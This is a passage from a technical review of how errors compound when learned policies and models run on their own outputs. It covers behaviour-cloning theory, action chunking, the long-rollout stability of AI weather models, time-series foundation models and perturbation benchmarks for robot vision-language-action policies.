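For some families of problems with open-loop stable plants, any learner that returns a "simple" policy will have a loss of at least a constant times 1.05ᵀε, up to a ceiling, on at least one problem in the family. A simple policy depends smoothly on the current state alone, and any randomness in it is the same in every state. The factor 1.05ᵀ, where T is the number of steps, is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

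A controller's errors can grow from step to step even on a plant that settles down by itself. Doing nothing would be safe there, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In the construction, the demonstrations show how the expert responds in some directions but not in one other. Any simple policy that copies the responses shown destabilises one of two possible plants in the hidden direction.

The other part allows plants that are unstable on their own, and the factor becomes 2ᵀ, which grows about 1,000-fold every ten steps. No policy can avoid this, even one that is random or remembers the whole run. For a task of 100 steps, this part requires a plant with at least 43 dimensions. In the one-dimensional example, a policy with memory can avoid this exponential growth by trying a correction, seeing whether the robot moved closer to the path, and inferring which of the two plants it is controlling.

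A simulation of the hard stable system illustrates what the theorem means for testing. During training, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its error in rollouts rose, so a developer who chose the version with the lowest held-out error would have picked one of the worst in rollouts. Random commands were closer to the expert's path than any of the learned policies.

However, these are worst-case results, which prove that bad problems exist but give little indication of how common they are. Foster and colleagues simulated a walking robot that takes continuous commands, and its losses did not grow with the length of the run. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the loss from plain cloning grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path. An evaluator should treat exponential growth as a possibility to rule out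 for a particular robot, rather than assume it.

Both parts also apply only to learners that never act during training. This includes offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data plus a reward. Neither part applies to reinforcement learning on the robot itself, or to DAgger and other schemes in which people correct the robot as it works. In these methods the policy's own errors produce the missing data, but on a physical system an imperfect policy then has to act near things it can damage.

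### Disturbing the demonstrations

Developers can collect some of the missing data without handing over control. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses one way to do this, noise injection. While the expert demonstrates, the developers add a small random disturbance to each command before the robot executes it, but record the command the expert intended. The disturbances knock the robot off its path, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back.

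In the 1.2x example, suppose a disturbance pushes the robot to x = 10ε. The expert commands −7ε. The strong policy outputs −6ε, an error of ε as before, but the weak policy outputs zero, an error of 7ε. Training on demonstrations like this penalises the weak policy's response, and testing on held-out ones reveals the error.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this is enough even when the plant is unstable on its own, if the expert keeps it stable and the expert, the plant and the learned policy are all smooth. The policy's squared error over a rollout is then at most proportional to T times its squared error on an equal mix of clean and disturbed demonstrations. This result is consistent with the exponential bound, which assumes that the learner is trained only on the expert's ordinary behaviour.

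The team added disturbances of about 0.4 to the commands of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose commands range from −1 to 1. Policies improved when the recorded training data contained the intended commands, but failed badly when it contained the disturbed ones. Clean demonstrations are also needed, because with only disturbed ones the robot stays slightly off the expert's normal path, and the policy can learn a slightly wrong version of that path. With both kinds of demonstration, a single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger, without requiring a half-trained policy to control the robot.

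The proof may not apply to real robots because it assumes smoothness, and contact is often abrupt, as when a finger touches a cup. Zhang and colleagues also note that random disturbances during demonstrations may be undesirable in very dexterous work.

### Reacting less often

Action chunks, which π0.7 and most other current robot policies use, can also stop errors from growing, because they make the policy react less often. Suppose a plant is open-loop stable, x' = 0.9x + u, but the policy has learned a bad response, u = +0.2x. If the policy reacts at every step, x' = 1.1x, so x grows by 10% per step and the robot drifts away.

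Now suppose the policy plans ten commands at once, using a model of the plant that is also wrong, x' = 0.5x + u. Under this model, the bad response would be harmless because deviations would shrink to 0.7x at each step. Starting from a deviation of 1, the policy plans the commands 0.2, 0.14, 0.098 and so on. These commands fade quickly, so the real plant's own damping reduces the deviation to 0.67 after ten steps. If the policy had reacted at every step, the deviation would have grown to 2.6.

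The deviation after a chunk of ℓ steps is 2 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.7^ℓ, which is above 1 for chunks of up to five steps and below 1 for longer ones. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result for plants that are open-loop stable and policies whose plans are stable under their own model of the plant. With long enough chunks, the rollout error is at most a constant times the error on expert data, whatever the length of the task. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the plant and the policy.

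On an unstable plant, planning commands in chunks increases the error. In the 1.2x example, the strong policy stays within 2ε of the path when it reacts at every step. If it plans ten commands at a time, each off by ε, it is 26ε away by the end of each chunk. HalfCheetah is unstable in this way, and chunking ruined its performance.

An evaluator needs to know what the policy's commands control. Many robot arms take commands for where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there and corrects for small bumps on the way. The policy is then commanding a system that is open-loop stable. A humanoid that has to keep its balance is stable in this sense only if a low-level controller keeps it upright.

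Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated arm that has to hang up a tool. The demonstrations came from a trained policy with full knowledge of the scene, so human habits and hidden objects could not explain any benefit. Executing slightly longer chunks of commands raised the success rate sharply. Training a policy to predict many commands but executing only the first one helped much less.

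### Why chunks help is still disputed

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) doubt that executing whole chunks is essential to chunking's benefit. They compare chunking with a delayed policy, which computes a new command at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. They trained policies on camera images and 50 human demonstrations for each task in Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Policies that reacted at every step succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%.

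Chunking helps partly because human demonstrators pause. In one drawer-opening task, they wait briefly once the gripper reaches the handle. The image doesn't change during the pause, so a policy given only the current image has no information about how long the pause has lasted. A policy that works from an older image can learn to move a fixed time after the gripper arrives. Across the 90 tasks, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one did. But the tasks where this advantage was large were not, in general, the ones where chunking helped most, so pauses cannot fully explain its benefit.

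Acting on older observations also reduces compounding error, because the policy had less time to drift before they were made. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, for a plant in which differences neither grow nor fade by themselves, using either chunks of k steps or a delay of k steps reduces the growth factor over T steps from 2ᵀ to about (k + 1) raised to the power T/k. For 100 steps and k = 20, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about 4 million, which is still too large for the guarantee to be useful in certifying a robot. Zhang and colleagues get a far better guarantee because they assume that the plant damps errors by itself.

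A delay also works in the 0.9x example. If the policy issues the command it would have planned five steps earlier, the deviation shrinks by 5% to 6% per step. The two accounts are therefore similar in that a bad response does less harm because the policy reacts to old information.

But a fixed delay did not match chunking everywhere. On four tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic, it fell short, badly so on the tool-hanging task. All figures are success rates in per cent:

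| Tasks | Reacting at every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several chunked policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to an ensemble effect. A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from the current observation and from earlier ones, so it behaves like a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. To test this, they picked a delay at random at every step, which uses all of these predictors without executing a whole chunk. This nearly closed the gap (see the "Random delay" column). Combining several separately trained chunked policies did better still, and more than tripled the success rate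 on Transport.

The ensemble explanation is plausible but incomplete. Ensembles usually reduce error by averaging, but averaging the predictions on Tool Hang gave a success rate of only 42.2%, compared with 71.8% for random delays. The table shows each method at its best chunk length or delay, so a developer who had to choose the setting in advance should expect somewhat lower success rates.

The pattern was similar on a real Franka arm, which had to put a carrot in a bowl, take bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup. The team trained a policy on 50 demonstrations of each task and ran each method 50 times per task. Reacting at every step did poorly, a fixed delay recovered part of the benefit of chunking, and random delays matched or beat chunking. With 50 runs, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so small differences between the methods could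 be due to chance.

All of these experiments ran at 15 to 20 commands a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies could no longer match chunking, although performance improved a lot when the team treated five consecutive commands as one action. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people update their movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so at high command rates neighbouring commands belong to one movement and need to fit together. π0.7 sends most of its robots 50 commands a second, so chunking probably gives it a benefit that a delay could not.

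## How forecasts degrade when a model runs on its own output

A forecast is autoregressive if the model uses each prediction as its next input. Aurora, a 1.3-billion-parameter weather model from Microsoft, works this way. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024) pretrained it to minimise the error of a single six-hour step, then fine-tuned it for uses such as five-day cyclone tracks and ten-day weather forecasts. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, almost all of which start from the model's own output.

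### Chaos and the model's own errors

Suppose that small differences between two states of the atmosphere grow by a factor g at every step. If the starting state is off by e₀ and the model adds a new error of at most ε at each step, the error after K steps is at most

gᴷe₀ + ε(1 + g + g² + … + gᴷ⁻¹)

The first term comes from chaos, and even a perfect model would have it because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly. The second comes from the model's own errors, so improving the model reduces only this term. With g = 1.1, e₀ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two terms are 6.7 and 5.7 after 20 steps, or five days. In the real atmosphere, error growth levels off once the forecast differs from reality as much as the weather on two unrelated days would differ.

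The formula overstates the model's reliability because it treats ε as fixed. In practice, ε tends to grow as the rollout drifts away from the training data, as it does for a robot.

Since Edward Lorenz's work in 1969, meteorologists have put the limit of useful day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the model GraphCast could reproduce past weather with some skill for at least 33 days when its starting states were optimised in hindsight. The same starting states helped another model, Pangu-Weather, but less, so the optimisation probably corrected some real errors in the starting states and offset some errors specific to GraphCast. Forecasters don't have that hindsight, so the result does not extend today's forecasts.

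### Eight weather models run for two years

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight models for 2,920 six-hour steps, or 730 days. Seven of them started on 1 January 2024 and FuXi a year earlier. Most were built for forecasts of up to about two weeks, so the test goes far beyond their intended use. The exception is DLESyM, a coarser model designed for climate simulation. The team compared the rollouts with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which all the models had trained, and looked for three types of failure:

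- **Blow-up** is exponential growth in the highest or lowest value anywhere on the globe. The test requires a close exponential fit over 30 days, and values that leave the historical range, widened by 20% on each side, within 120 days.
- **Loss of seasonality** means that the forecast strays too far from the normal weather for the date. The team set the limit by shifting the real record by 30 days and measuring how wrong it then looked. A forecast fails if it stays over the limit for 15 days.
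- **Excess small-scale energy** means that patterns less than 400 km across are stronger than at any time in the record for 1990 to 2019, for more than 30 days.

The table gives the day each failure began for temperature two metres above the ground. If the earliest day across up to nine variables is different, it follows in brackets.

| Model | Parameters | Blow-up | Loss of seasonality | Excess small-scale energy |
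|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1.3 billion | None | None (161) | None |
| SFNO | 289 million | None | None | None (142) |
| Pangu-Weather | 256 million | None | 126 (121) | None |
| AIFS | 253 million | 268 (21) | 516 (496) | 226 (15) |
| GraphCast | 37 million | 370 (315) | 156 (147) | 37 (10) |
| FourCastNet | 75 million | 10 | 15 | 11 (8) |
| DLESyM | 3.5 million | None | None | None (14) |
| FuXi | 4.7 billion | 5 (2) | 109 (70) | 12 (5) |

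Size did not protect a model. The largest, FuXi, was among the first to fail, while the smallest was among the most stable.

A blow-up time is the start of the 30-day window in which the growth is exponential, so FuXi's "5" does not mean that its temperatures were absurd on day 5. The "21" for AIFS, ECMWF's single-forecast model, refers to the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (roughly 5.5 km up), which grew without limit near the poles while values elsewhere stayed realistic. This is of little concern for ten-day AIFS forecasts, but it is a problem for extending the model to a two-month outlook.

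A single rollout can also give a misleading picture of a model's stability. SFNO never blew up in the run shown in the table, but over ten starting dates, its temperature at 100 hPa (about 16 km up) blew up after 546 days on average, with a standard deviation of 233 days. An ensemble version of AIFS was less stable than the single-forecast version, and its near-surface temperature started to blow up after 26 days.

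### Small ripples

In GraphCast and AIFS, excess energy first appeared in the smallest patterns and then spread to larger ones. If a model strengthens a faint ripple by 1% at each step, the ripple grows by 82% over the 60 steps of a 15-day forecast, which may go unnoticed. Over 2,920 steps, or two years, it would grow about 4 trillion times. A 15-day test can hardly distinguish this model from one that weakens the ripple by 1% at each step, which would effectively remove it over two years.

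Lehmann and colleagues added random noise to the starting fields, as large as each variable's normal variation, and compared the result with a rollout started without the noise. The difference between the two rollouts leveled off in Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather but grew exponentially in GraphCast. AIFS gave mixed results. Only Aurora and SFNO turned the noisy fields back into realistic weather. Pangu-Weather removed the noise but settled into an unrealistic state. With ten times as much noise, SFNO's rollouts also diverged, but Aurora's did not.

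Aurora produced realistic weather after about 50 steps even when its starting fields were a picture of a cat. A model that cleans up small errors is stable, but it can also turn a corrupted input into a plausible forecast that gives an operator no sign of the fault.

Noise removal also makes chaos harder to measure. The difference between the clean and noisy rollouts typically shrank at first, then grew as the two developed different weather. Estimates of the atmosphere's natural error growth made by slightly perturbing such a model may therefore be too low.

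In the wrong-date test, Aurora and AIFS started from the weather of 1 January with the date input set to 1 June. Within days, both models' forecasts shifted from January conditions towards June weather. Holding the date fixed removed the seasons altogether. The realistic seasonal cycle in a long Aurora rollout therefore depends heavily on the date input, and a bug in a date field could produce a convincing forecast for the wrong season. Pangu-Weather has no date input, which probably explains why its rollouts lost the seasons and became nearly constant.

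### A slightly worse score and a much worse rollout

The most important result for testers comes from smaller versions of Aurora and SFNO that Lehmann and colleagues trained. They removed the skip connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. This worsened single-step validation loss by only about 5% in SFNO and 11% in Aurora, but near-surface temperature lost its seasonality after 78 days in SFNO and 8 days in Aurora.

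A developer comparing one-step scores might well accept a loss of 5% or 11% in exchange for a simpler or faster model. A ten-day test would probably have revealed the problem with the Aurora variant, but it would have ended more than two months before the SFNO variant failed.

Other changes had effects that were hard to predict. Training the small Aurora to predict the change in the weather instead of the next state made its near-surface temperature blow up after 72 days, but the same change improved SFNO. Shrinking Aurora from 113 million parameters to 21 million destroyed its realistic seasonal cycle, but cutting its atmospheric levels from 13 to 3 did not. During training, one-step accuracy was only moderately correlated with seasonal accuracy, which could differ a lot between neighbouring saved versions. Evaluators should therefore repeat the rollout test on the exact version to be deployed.

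### Telling blurring from stability

A forecast can also stay stable by becoming blurred. Let u be the real weather, û the forecast, and c the climatology, the long-term average for that place and date. Averaged over the map, the squared error is

(û − c)² + (u − c)² − 2(û − c)(u − c)

Far beyond the limit of predictability, a forecast's departures from climatology are uncorrelated with those of the real weather, so the forecast's mean squared error is the sum of the two mean squared departures. If the real weather's mean squared departure is 1, a forecast with equally variable weather has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. A forecast blurred until it only repeats climatology has an error of 0 + 1 = 1, half that of the realistic forecast, even though it gives no information about how the weather on a given day will differ from average.

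The three failure tests would not catch it either. The seasonality test flags the ratio of the first term to the second only when it is too high, and the energy test flags only an excess. A program that printed the climatology for each date would pass all three. Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Beyond Local Accuracy* that an overly smooth prediction can look stable in pretrained simulators of fluid flow and other physical processes. In their tests, error over the full rollout was higher than over its early steps in 140 of 144 cases, with a median ratio of 2.04. Walrus, the model with the lowest full-rollout error in most cases, had a median ratio of 2.70, so a low ratio is not a good way to choose a model.

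Multi-step training, a popular remedy that resembles DAgger, runs the model for several steps on its own output and trains it on the error at the end. This can improve stability but needs a lot of memory. In 200-step rollouts of a physics model, *HERO* (2026) found that training on self-generated states delayed the growth of error but left a similar long-range trend. In chaotic systems, training over too many steps also encourages blurred forecasts, because once the real path is unpredictable, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the possible paths. The small SFNO kept a realistic seasonal cycle for four years without multi-step training, so such training is not always necessary.

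### A rollout check

An evaluator can apply these findings to a weather model as follows:

1. Run the model to its intended horizon and then several times further, from about ten starting dates in different seasons. Failures beyond the intended horizon are a warning about the margin, and do not by themselves disqualify the model.
2. Plot the regional minimum and maximum as well as the average, starting with the Arctic and Antarctic. On a regular latitude-longitude grid the cells are crowded together near the poles, and instabilities often appear there first. A global average can look normal while a few polar cells blow up.
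3. Check each variable separately. The height of the 500 hPa surface was the first to show excess small-scale energy in most of the eight models, and humidity and temperature at 100 hPa were Aurora's only failures.
4. Plot energy against pattern size at several lead times, with both an upper and a lower limit from the historical record. Rising energy at small scales suggests a coming blow-up, while falling energy means blurring.
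5. Plot the forecast's squared departure from climatology divided by the real one. It should stay near 1. A value near 0 means that the model is forecasting averages, and a value that rises and falls with the calendar suggests that it is stuck in one season.
6. Look at the maps. After 250 days, GraphCast's winds had visible artefacts that the energy test missed because they covered too small an area.
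7. Repeat the noise and wrong-date tests, and make sure that something outside the model checks its inputs.

Passing all of these still leaves open whether the model gets extremes right, which needs a separate test.

### Predicting every step at once

Some models, such as Chronos-2, produce the whole forecast in one pass instead of feeding predictions back. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) compares the two approaches using the error bound above. A recursive model's own errors contribute at most ε(1 + g + … + gᴷ⁻¹), whereas a direct model makes a single error, δ, at step K. With g = 1.1 and K = 24, the sum is 88, so the direct model has the better bound if δ is less than 88 times ε. With g = 0.9, differences shrink and the sum is only 9. The disadvantage of direct prediction is that the state 24 steps ahead is usually harder to learn than the next one.

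Recursion also tends to make a forecast overconfident. Suppose a quantity changes at random by about 1 unit per step, and a model forecasts ten steps at a time, feeding back its median prediction as if it were an observation. After 100 steps the true standard deviation is 10, but the model's last pass allows for only ten steps of uncertainty, or about 3.2. Its 80% interval would contain the outcome only 31% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found this overconfidence in all the recursive time-series models it tested, on data ranging from shopping to blood glucose. The overconfidence was worst when each pass covered only a few steps. Models that could forecast far ahead without recursion tended to be better calibrated.

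The same model can forecast directly or recursively, depending on the length of the forecast requested. *ECHO* (2026) used an interface to Google's TimesFM 2.5 that returned at most 128 steps per call, so a 720-step forecast took six calls, five of them partly based on earlier predictions. A user who sees only the finished curve may not know that the forecast was recursive.

However, recursion may add little error if the rollout is well designed. *t₀* (2026) describes a model that carries five possible paths forward instead of one median. The model forecast 138 series, including electricity use, solar power and road traffic, for 3,072 steps, or 32 days of quarter-hourly data. Beyond the first 1,024 steps, recursive and single-pass forecasts had almost the same error, 1.31 and 1.32 times that of a forecast restarted from real data every 1,024 steps. Restarting every 32 steps cut the error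 to 0.54 times that baseline. An operator who can reissue a forecast as new readings arrive will gain far more from doing so than from choosing between recursive and single-pass forecasting.

### Energy and industrial data

Pretrained time-series models do well on energy data one to three days ahead. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with tree-based models tuned separately for each series, using 54 datasets. The median root mean square error, divided by the average size of the quantity, was 0.472 for Chronos-2 with weather and calendar data and 0.611 for XGBoost, the best of the tuned models. XGBoost forecast recursively, but a version that predicted all steps at once did worse, at 0.644, so recursion does not explain XGBoost's higher error.

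Errors varied widely around the overall median. Chronos-2's error was 0.038 for the category that includes national electricity demand, 0.79 for single households and 2.45 for the reserves that keep the grid in balance. In the last case, the typical error was more than twice the average size of the quantity. Errors also rose with the forecast horizon in tests of up to 1,000 steps.

A useful minimum standard is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last day, week or other cycle. Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026), of the industrial software company Cognite, tested three pretrained models on 187 tasks in *IND-Eval*. TimesFM-3, the best overall, had 71% of the naive forecast's error. This figure was 35% on data from a metro train's compressor but 92% on offshore drilling data, where even the best of the three models had 90%. Forecast horizons in the six sources chosen for their industrial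 character ran from five minutes to two days, so the benchmark gives little support for forecasts of a plant weeks ahead.

Some published scores may also be too good because the test data were in the training data. *t₀* tests day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. The error of a small version of Chronos-2 was 48% of the naive forecast's error in late 2014, a period included in a widely used training collection, and 60% in late 2024, which that collection does not cover. The later period was harder to forecast, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. Both tests also supplied the actual temperature for the day ahead, which no operator would have.

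Longer horizons can reverse the ranking of forecasting methods. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) used artificial series generated from nine known processes, so the series could not have been in any model's training data. Over 12 steps, the average error of TimesFM-3, a pretrained model, was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length of history. Over steps 25 to 48, even excluding the process on which the pretrained models did worst, its highest ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for AutoARIMA, a classical statistical method.

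That process rises and then levels off, as a tank does when it fills. Given 200 past readings, with the series already flat at about 200, three pretrained models forecast a decline:

| Method | Average forecast at step 48 | Scaled error over 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | About 200 | 1.11 |
| AutoARIMA | – | 2.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 5.30 |
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 12.22 |

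Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why the forecasts degrade. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 can both predict 48 steps in one pass, which rules out feeding back bad predictions as the cause. The test used simulated series, whereas a real plant would usually supply other clues, such as a valve position. But the test takes only minutes to repeat, and an operator should try it before relying on such a model, using flat, ramping and suddenly shifted versions of the plant's own signals. The operator should then plot the model's error at every horizon beside the errors from simply repeating the last value and the last cycle. The model is usable up to the horizon where it stops beating these two baselines.

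## Testing a robot policy under changed conditions

A policy that keeps its own errors small can still fail when a lens gets dirty, a user rewords an instruction or the network slows down. Evaluators test for this by introducing such changes, called perturbations, usually in simulation, and counting how many tasks the robot still completes.

### Where a change enters

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, sort perturbations by the point where they enter the control loop, and test each one at three strengths. These are five of their 22:

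| Where it enters | Example | Mildest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Share of the image hidden by an obstruction | 10% | 40% |
| Instruction | Irrelevant extra clauses | 1 | 3 |
| Joint sensing | Typical error in the reported position of the hand | 1 cm and 5° | 5 cm and 15° |
| Action execution | Delay before a command takes effect | 1 step | 5 steps |
| Scene or physics | Change in the mass and friction of objects | Up to 1.25 times | Up to 2 times |

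Engineers can use this classification to find what needs repair, since a better camera does not fix late commands. The boundaries between categories are partly a matter of convention. A lamp is part of the scene, but its light reaches the policy only through the camera, so Chen and colleagues count lighting as a camera change. Other tests define the categories differently, so "vision" scores from different benchmarks are not comparable.

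### Why an early change can decide the outcome

The effects of a disturbance can grow from step to step, as a policy's own errors do, so a disturbance early in a task can do more harm than a later one. It can also spoil something the rest of the task depends on, as when the gripper knocks over the cup it was supposed to fill.

In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured how the timing of a visual disruption affected SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on ten long simulated tasks. They blurred or fogged both camera images from a chosen point until the end of the run. SmolVLA succeeded 71.5% of the time with clear images, 53.9% when the disruption began three-quarters of the way through, and 33.5% when it began a tenth of the way through.

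An early start also means more time with bad images, so this comparison does not isolate timing. In a more informative second experiment, the disruption began somewhere in the middle of the run, and in some runs it cleared after eight action chunks (64 commands). The success rate was 43.9% when the disruption lasted and 57.2% when it cleared. About half of the loss therefore remained even after the camera images returned to normal.

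### A paired test

In a paired test, the evaluator first runs a task unperturbed from a fixed starting state and random seed. The evaluator then repeats the task with one perturbation at several strengths, keeping the seed, goal and success check the same. Because both runs in a pair begin identically, a difference between them is less likely to come from an easier object position in one run.

An evaluator cannot replay a physical robot trial from a random seed, but can still control the object's starting position. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol that changes one condition at a time, such as background or lighting, and tests each change with the object placed at the same 3 × 3 grid of positions.

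The results need two measures:

change in success = perturbed success − clean success

relative success = perturbed success ÷ clean success

Percentage-point loss and relative success can rank models differently. In tests by Chen and colleagues, UniVLA's success rate fell from 79.0% to 39.7% under changed conditions, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 92.5% to 48.6%. UniVLA lost fewer percentage points (39.3 against 43.9) but also kept a smaller share of its clean success (50.2% against 52.6%). Relative success is useful for comparing how sensitive models are to changed conditions. Someone deciding whether to use a robot needs the absolute success rate under those conditions, because a high clean success rate does not make up for failing half the tasks.

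Counting the pairs whose outcome changed in each direction is also useful. A fall from 90 to 80 successes in 100 could mean that 10 successes became failures, or that 20 did while 10 failures became successes. The second pattern suggests that luck, or some unstable part of the task, strongly influences the result.

### Seven models and 93,800 rollouts

Chen and colleagues used 40 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop jobs such as putting a bowl on a stove. With 22 perturbations, three strengths and five seeds, that makes 13,200 perturbed rollouts per model, plus 200 clean ones. They tested seven publicly available models:

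| Model | Clean success (%) | Perturbed success (%) | Relative success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 50.2 |

On the clean test, the four models in the middle of this table (TBD-VLA, GR00T, AVA-VLA and CogACT) were within three successes of one another in 200 rollouts, too close to rank with much confidence. Under perturbation, their success rates spread over ten percentage points, and CogACT overtook both GR00T and AVA-VLA. The best model and the two worst kept their ranks.

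An average over the 22 perturbations hides differences that an operator needs to know about. Some changes hurt every model. Hiding part of the image left the models with 23% to 44% of their clean success, and delaying the execution of commands left them with 42% to 59%. The effect of motion blur varied more between models, leaving UniVLA with 2% of its clean success and TBD-VLA with 69%. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to about 1% success, while the other five models kept 60% or more.

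π0.5 and TBD-VLA have similar averages but quite different weaknesses. The figures are success rates in per cent at the mild, medium and strong settings:

| Perturbation | π0.5 | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 65.0, 34.5, 0.5 | 65.5, 66.5, 64.5 |
| Missing joint readings | 69.5, 72.5, 70.5 | 68.0, 39.5, 0.5 |
| Delayed commands | 72.5, 63.5, 35.0 | 65.0, 55.0, 42.5 |
| Moved camera | 68.5, 46.0, 31.5 | 66.5, 62.5, 49.5 |
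| Extra objects on the table | 75.5, 82.0, 93.0 | 78.5, 79.0, 88.0 |

A factory with fast-moving cameras should avoid π0.5, and one with an unreliable joint sensor should avoid TBD-VLA. The strength of the changes matters too, since testing only the mild settings would have revealed neither weakness.

### A reason to doubt the size of the drop

The last row of the table is odd, because π0.5 did better with five extra objects than with one. Its success rate also dropped surprisingly far under mild changes, from 97% in clean rollouts to between 60.5% and 76% at the mildest setting of each of the 22 perturbations. One of those settings adds image noise of about 1% of the brightness range, which a person would barely see.

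Chen and colleagues do not explain this. Part of the drop may come from something in the set-up of the perturbed runs other than the perturbations. Another team's results also suggest this. In *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Gaussian image noise lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 3 points, whereas the mildest noise in LIBERO-MOR lowered it by 28. The noise and the model versions may differ, but a gap that large needs an explanation. The differences between perturbations, and between strengths, are probably more trustworthy than the overall fall from 79–97% to 40–63%.

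Evaluators can check for this problem with a sham run, which uses all the perturbation software with the strength set to zero. The success rate should match the clean rate. If it is 75% instead of 97%, the test setup caused the 22-point drop. π0.5's success rate under the strongest delay would then be 47% of the sham rate, compared with 36% of the clean rate.

The overall average also doesn't predict success in use, because it weights all 22 perturbations equally, and ten of them affect the camera while only two affect the scene. An operator can get a better forecast by multiplying the success rate in each condition by the share of tasks expected to meet that condition, then adding the results. If 95% of tasks were clean, 4% had a one-step delay and 1% had two-fifths of the image hidden, π0.5 would succeed about 95% of the time.

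### When robustness means that an input has no effect

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Changes to the camera position and the arm's starting posture did the most damage. The success rate of π0, an older relative of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with changed camera positions and to 6.6% with changed starting postures. Some of these changes were large, with the camera up to twice as far away or swung well around the scene. Newer models do much better. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, October 2026) measured success rates for π0.5 of 75% to 85% with changed starting postures, depending on the group of tasks, and 49% to 84% with changed camera positions.

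Rewording the instruction lowered success only slightly for several of the models that Fei and colleagues tested. To find out why, they ran OpenVLA-OFT with no instruction, and its success on one group of tasks barely changed. When they changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The policy was selecting its task from the scene, so the wording of the instruction made no difference.

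*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ACT, a small policy trained from scratch. ACT did almost as well with random English words as with the correct instruction. π0.5 was more sensitive to wording, and paraphrasing the instruction on two-armed tasks cut its success rate by 64% in relative terms. A perturbation test should therefore include changes that ought to alter what the robot does as well as changes that ought not to.

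This makes the collapse of OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-MOR puzzling, since an extra clause should not cause a policy that ignores its instruction to fail. Training may explain this. Chen and colleagues used a version trained jointly on all four groups of tasks, where the same scene can come with different goals and the instruction is needed to tell them apart, whereas a version trained on one group can more often infer the task from the picture. The collapse appears to be real, because Xie and colleagues also found a success rate of about 2% when they added plausible but irrelevant descriptions.

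Colosseum V2 provides further evidence that clean success is a poor guide to robustness. It covers 28 tasks with one or two arms and 19 perturbations, with 200 episodes for each combination of task and perturbation. ACT had higher clean success than π0.5, 29% against 21% with one arm and 45% against 13% with two. Visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 percentage points on average and π0.5's by only 8 to 10. This comparison somewhat favors π0.5, because a policy with a low success rate has fewer points to lose. LIBERO-Pro, another extension of LIBERO, varies the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings while keeping each task feasible. Higham and colleagues report that models that did well on the original tasks failed under simple changes.

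### Changes in runs that still succeed

A success rate also treats a clumsy success the same as a clean one. Higham and colleagues show a run in which π0.5 drops a bowl, picks it up again and puts it on the plate, which the simulator records as a success. They therefore measured how the robot moved in successful runs. One of their measures is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which they calculate from four successive positions of the hand:

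jerk = (x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) / Δt³

where Δt is the time between positions. High jerk wears out the arm and can alarm people nearby.

On one group of ten tasks, changed camera positions left π0.5 and another model, VLANeXt, with almost the same success rate. Their successful runs changed by very different amounts:

| Model | Success (%) | Duration | Average jerk | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
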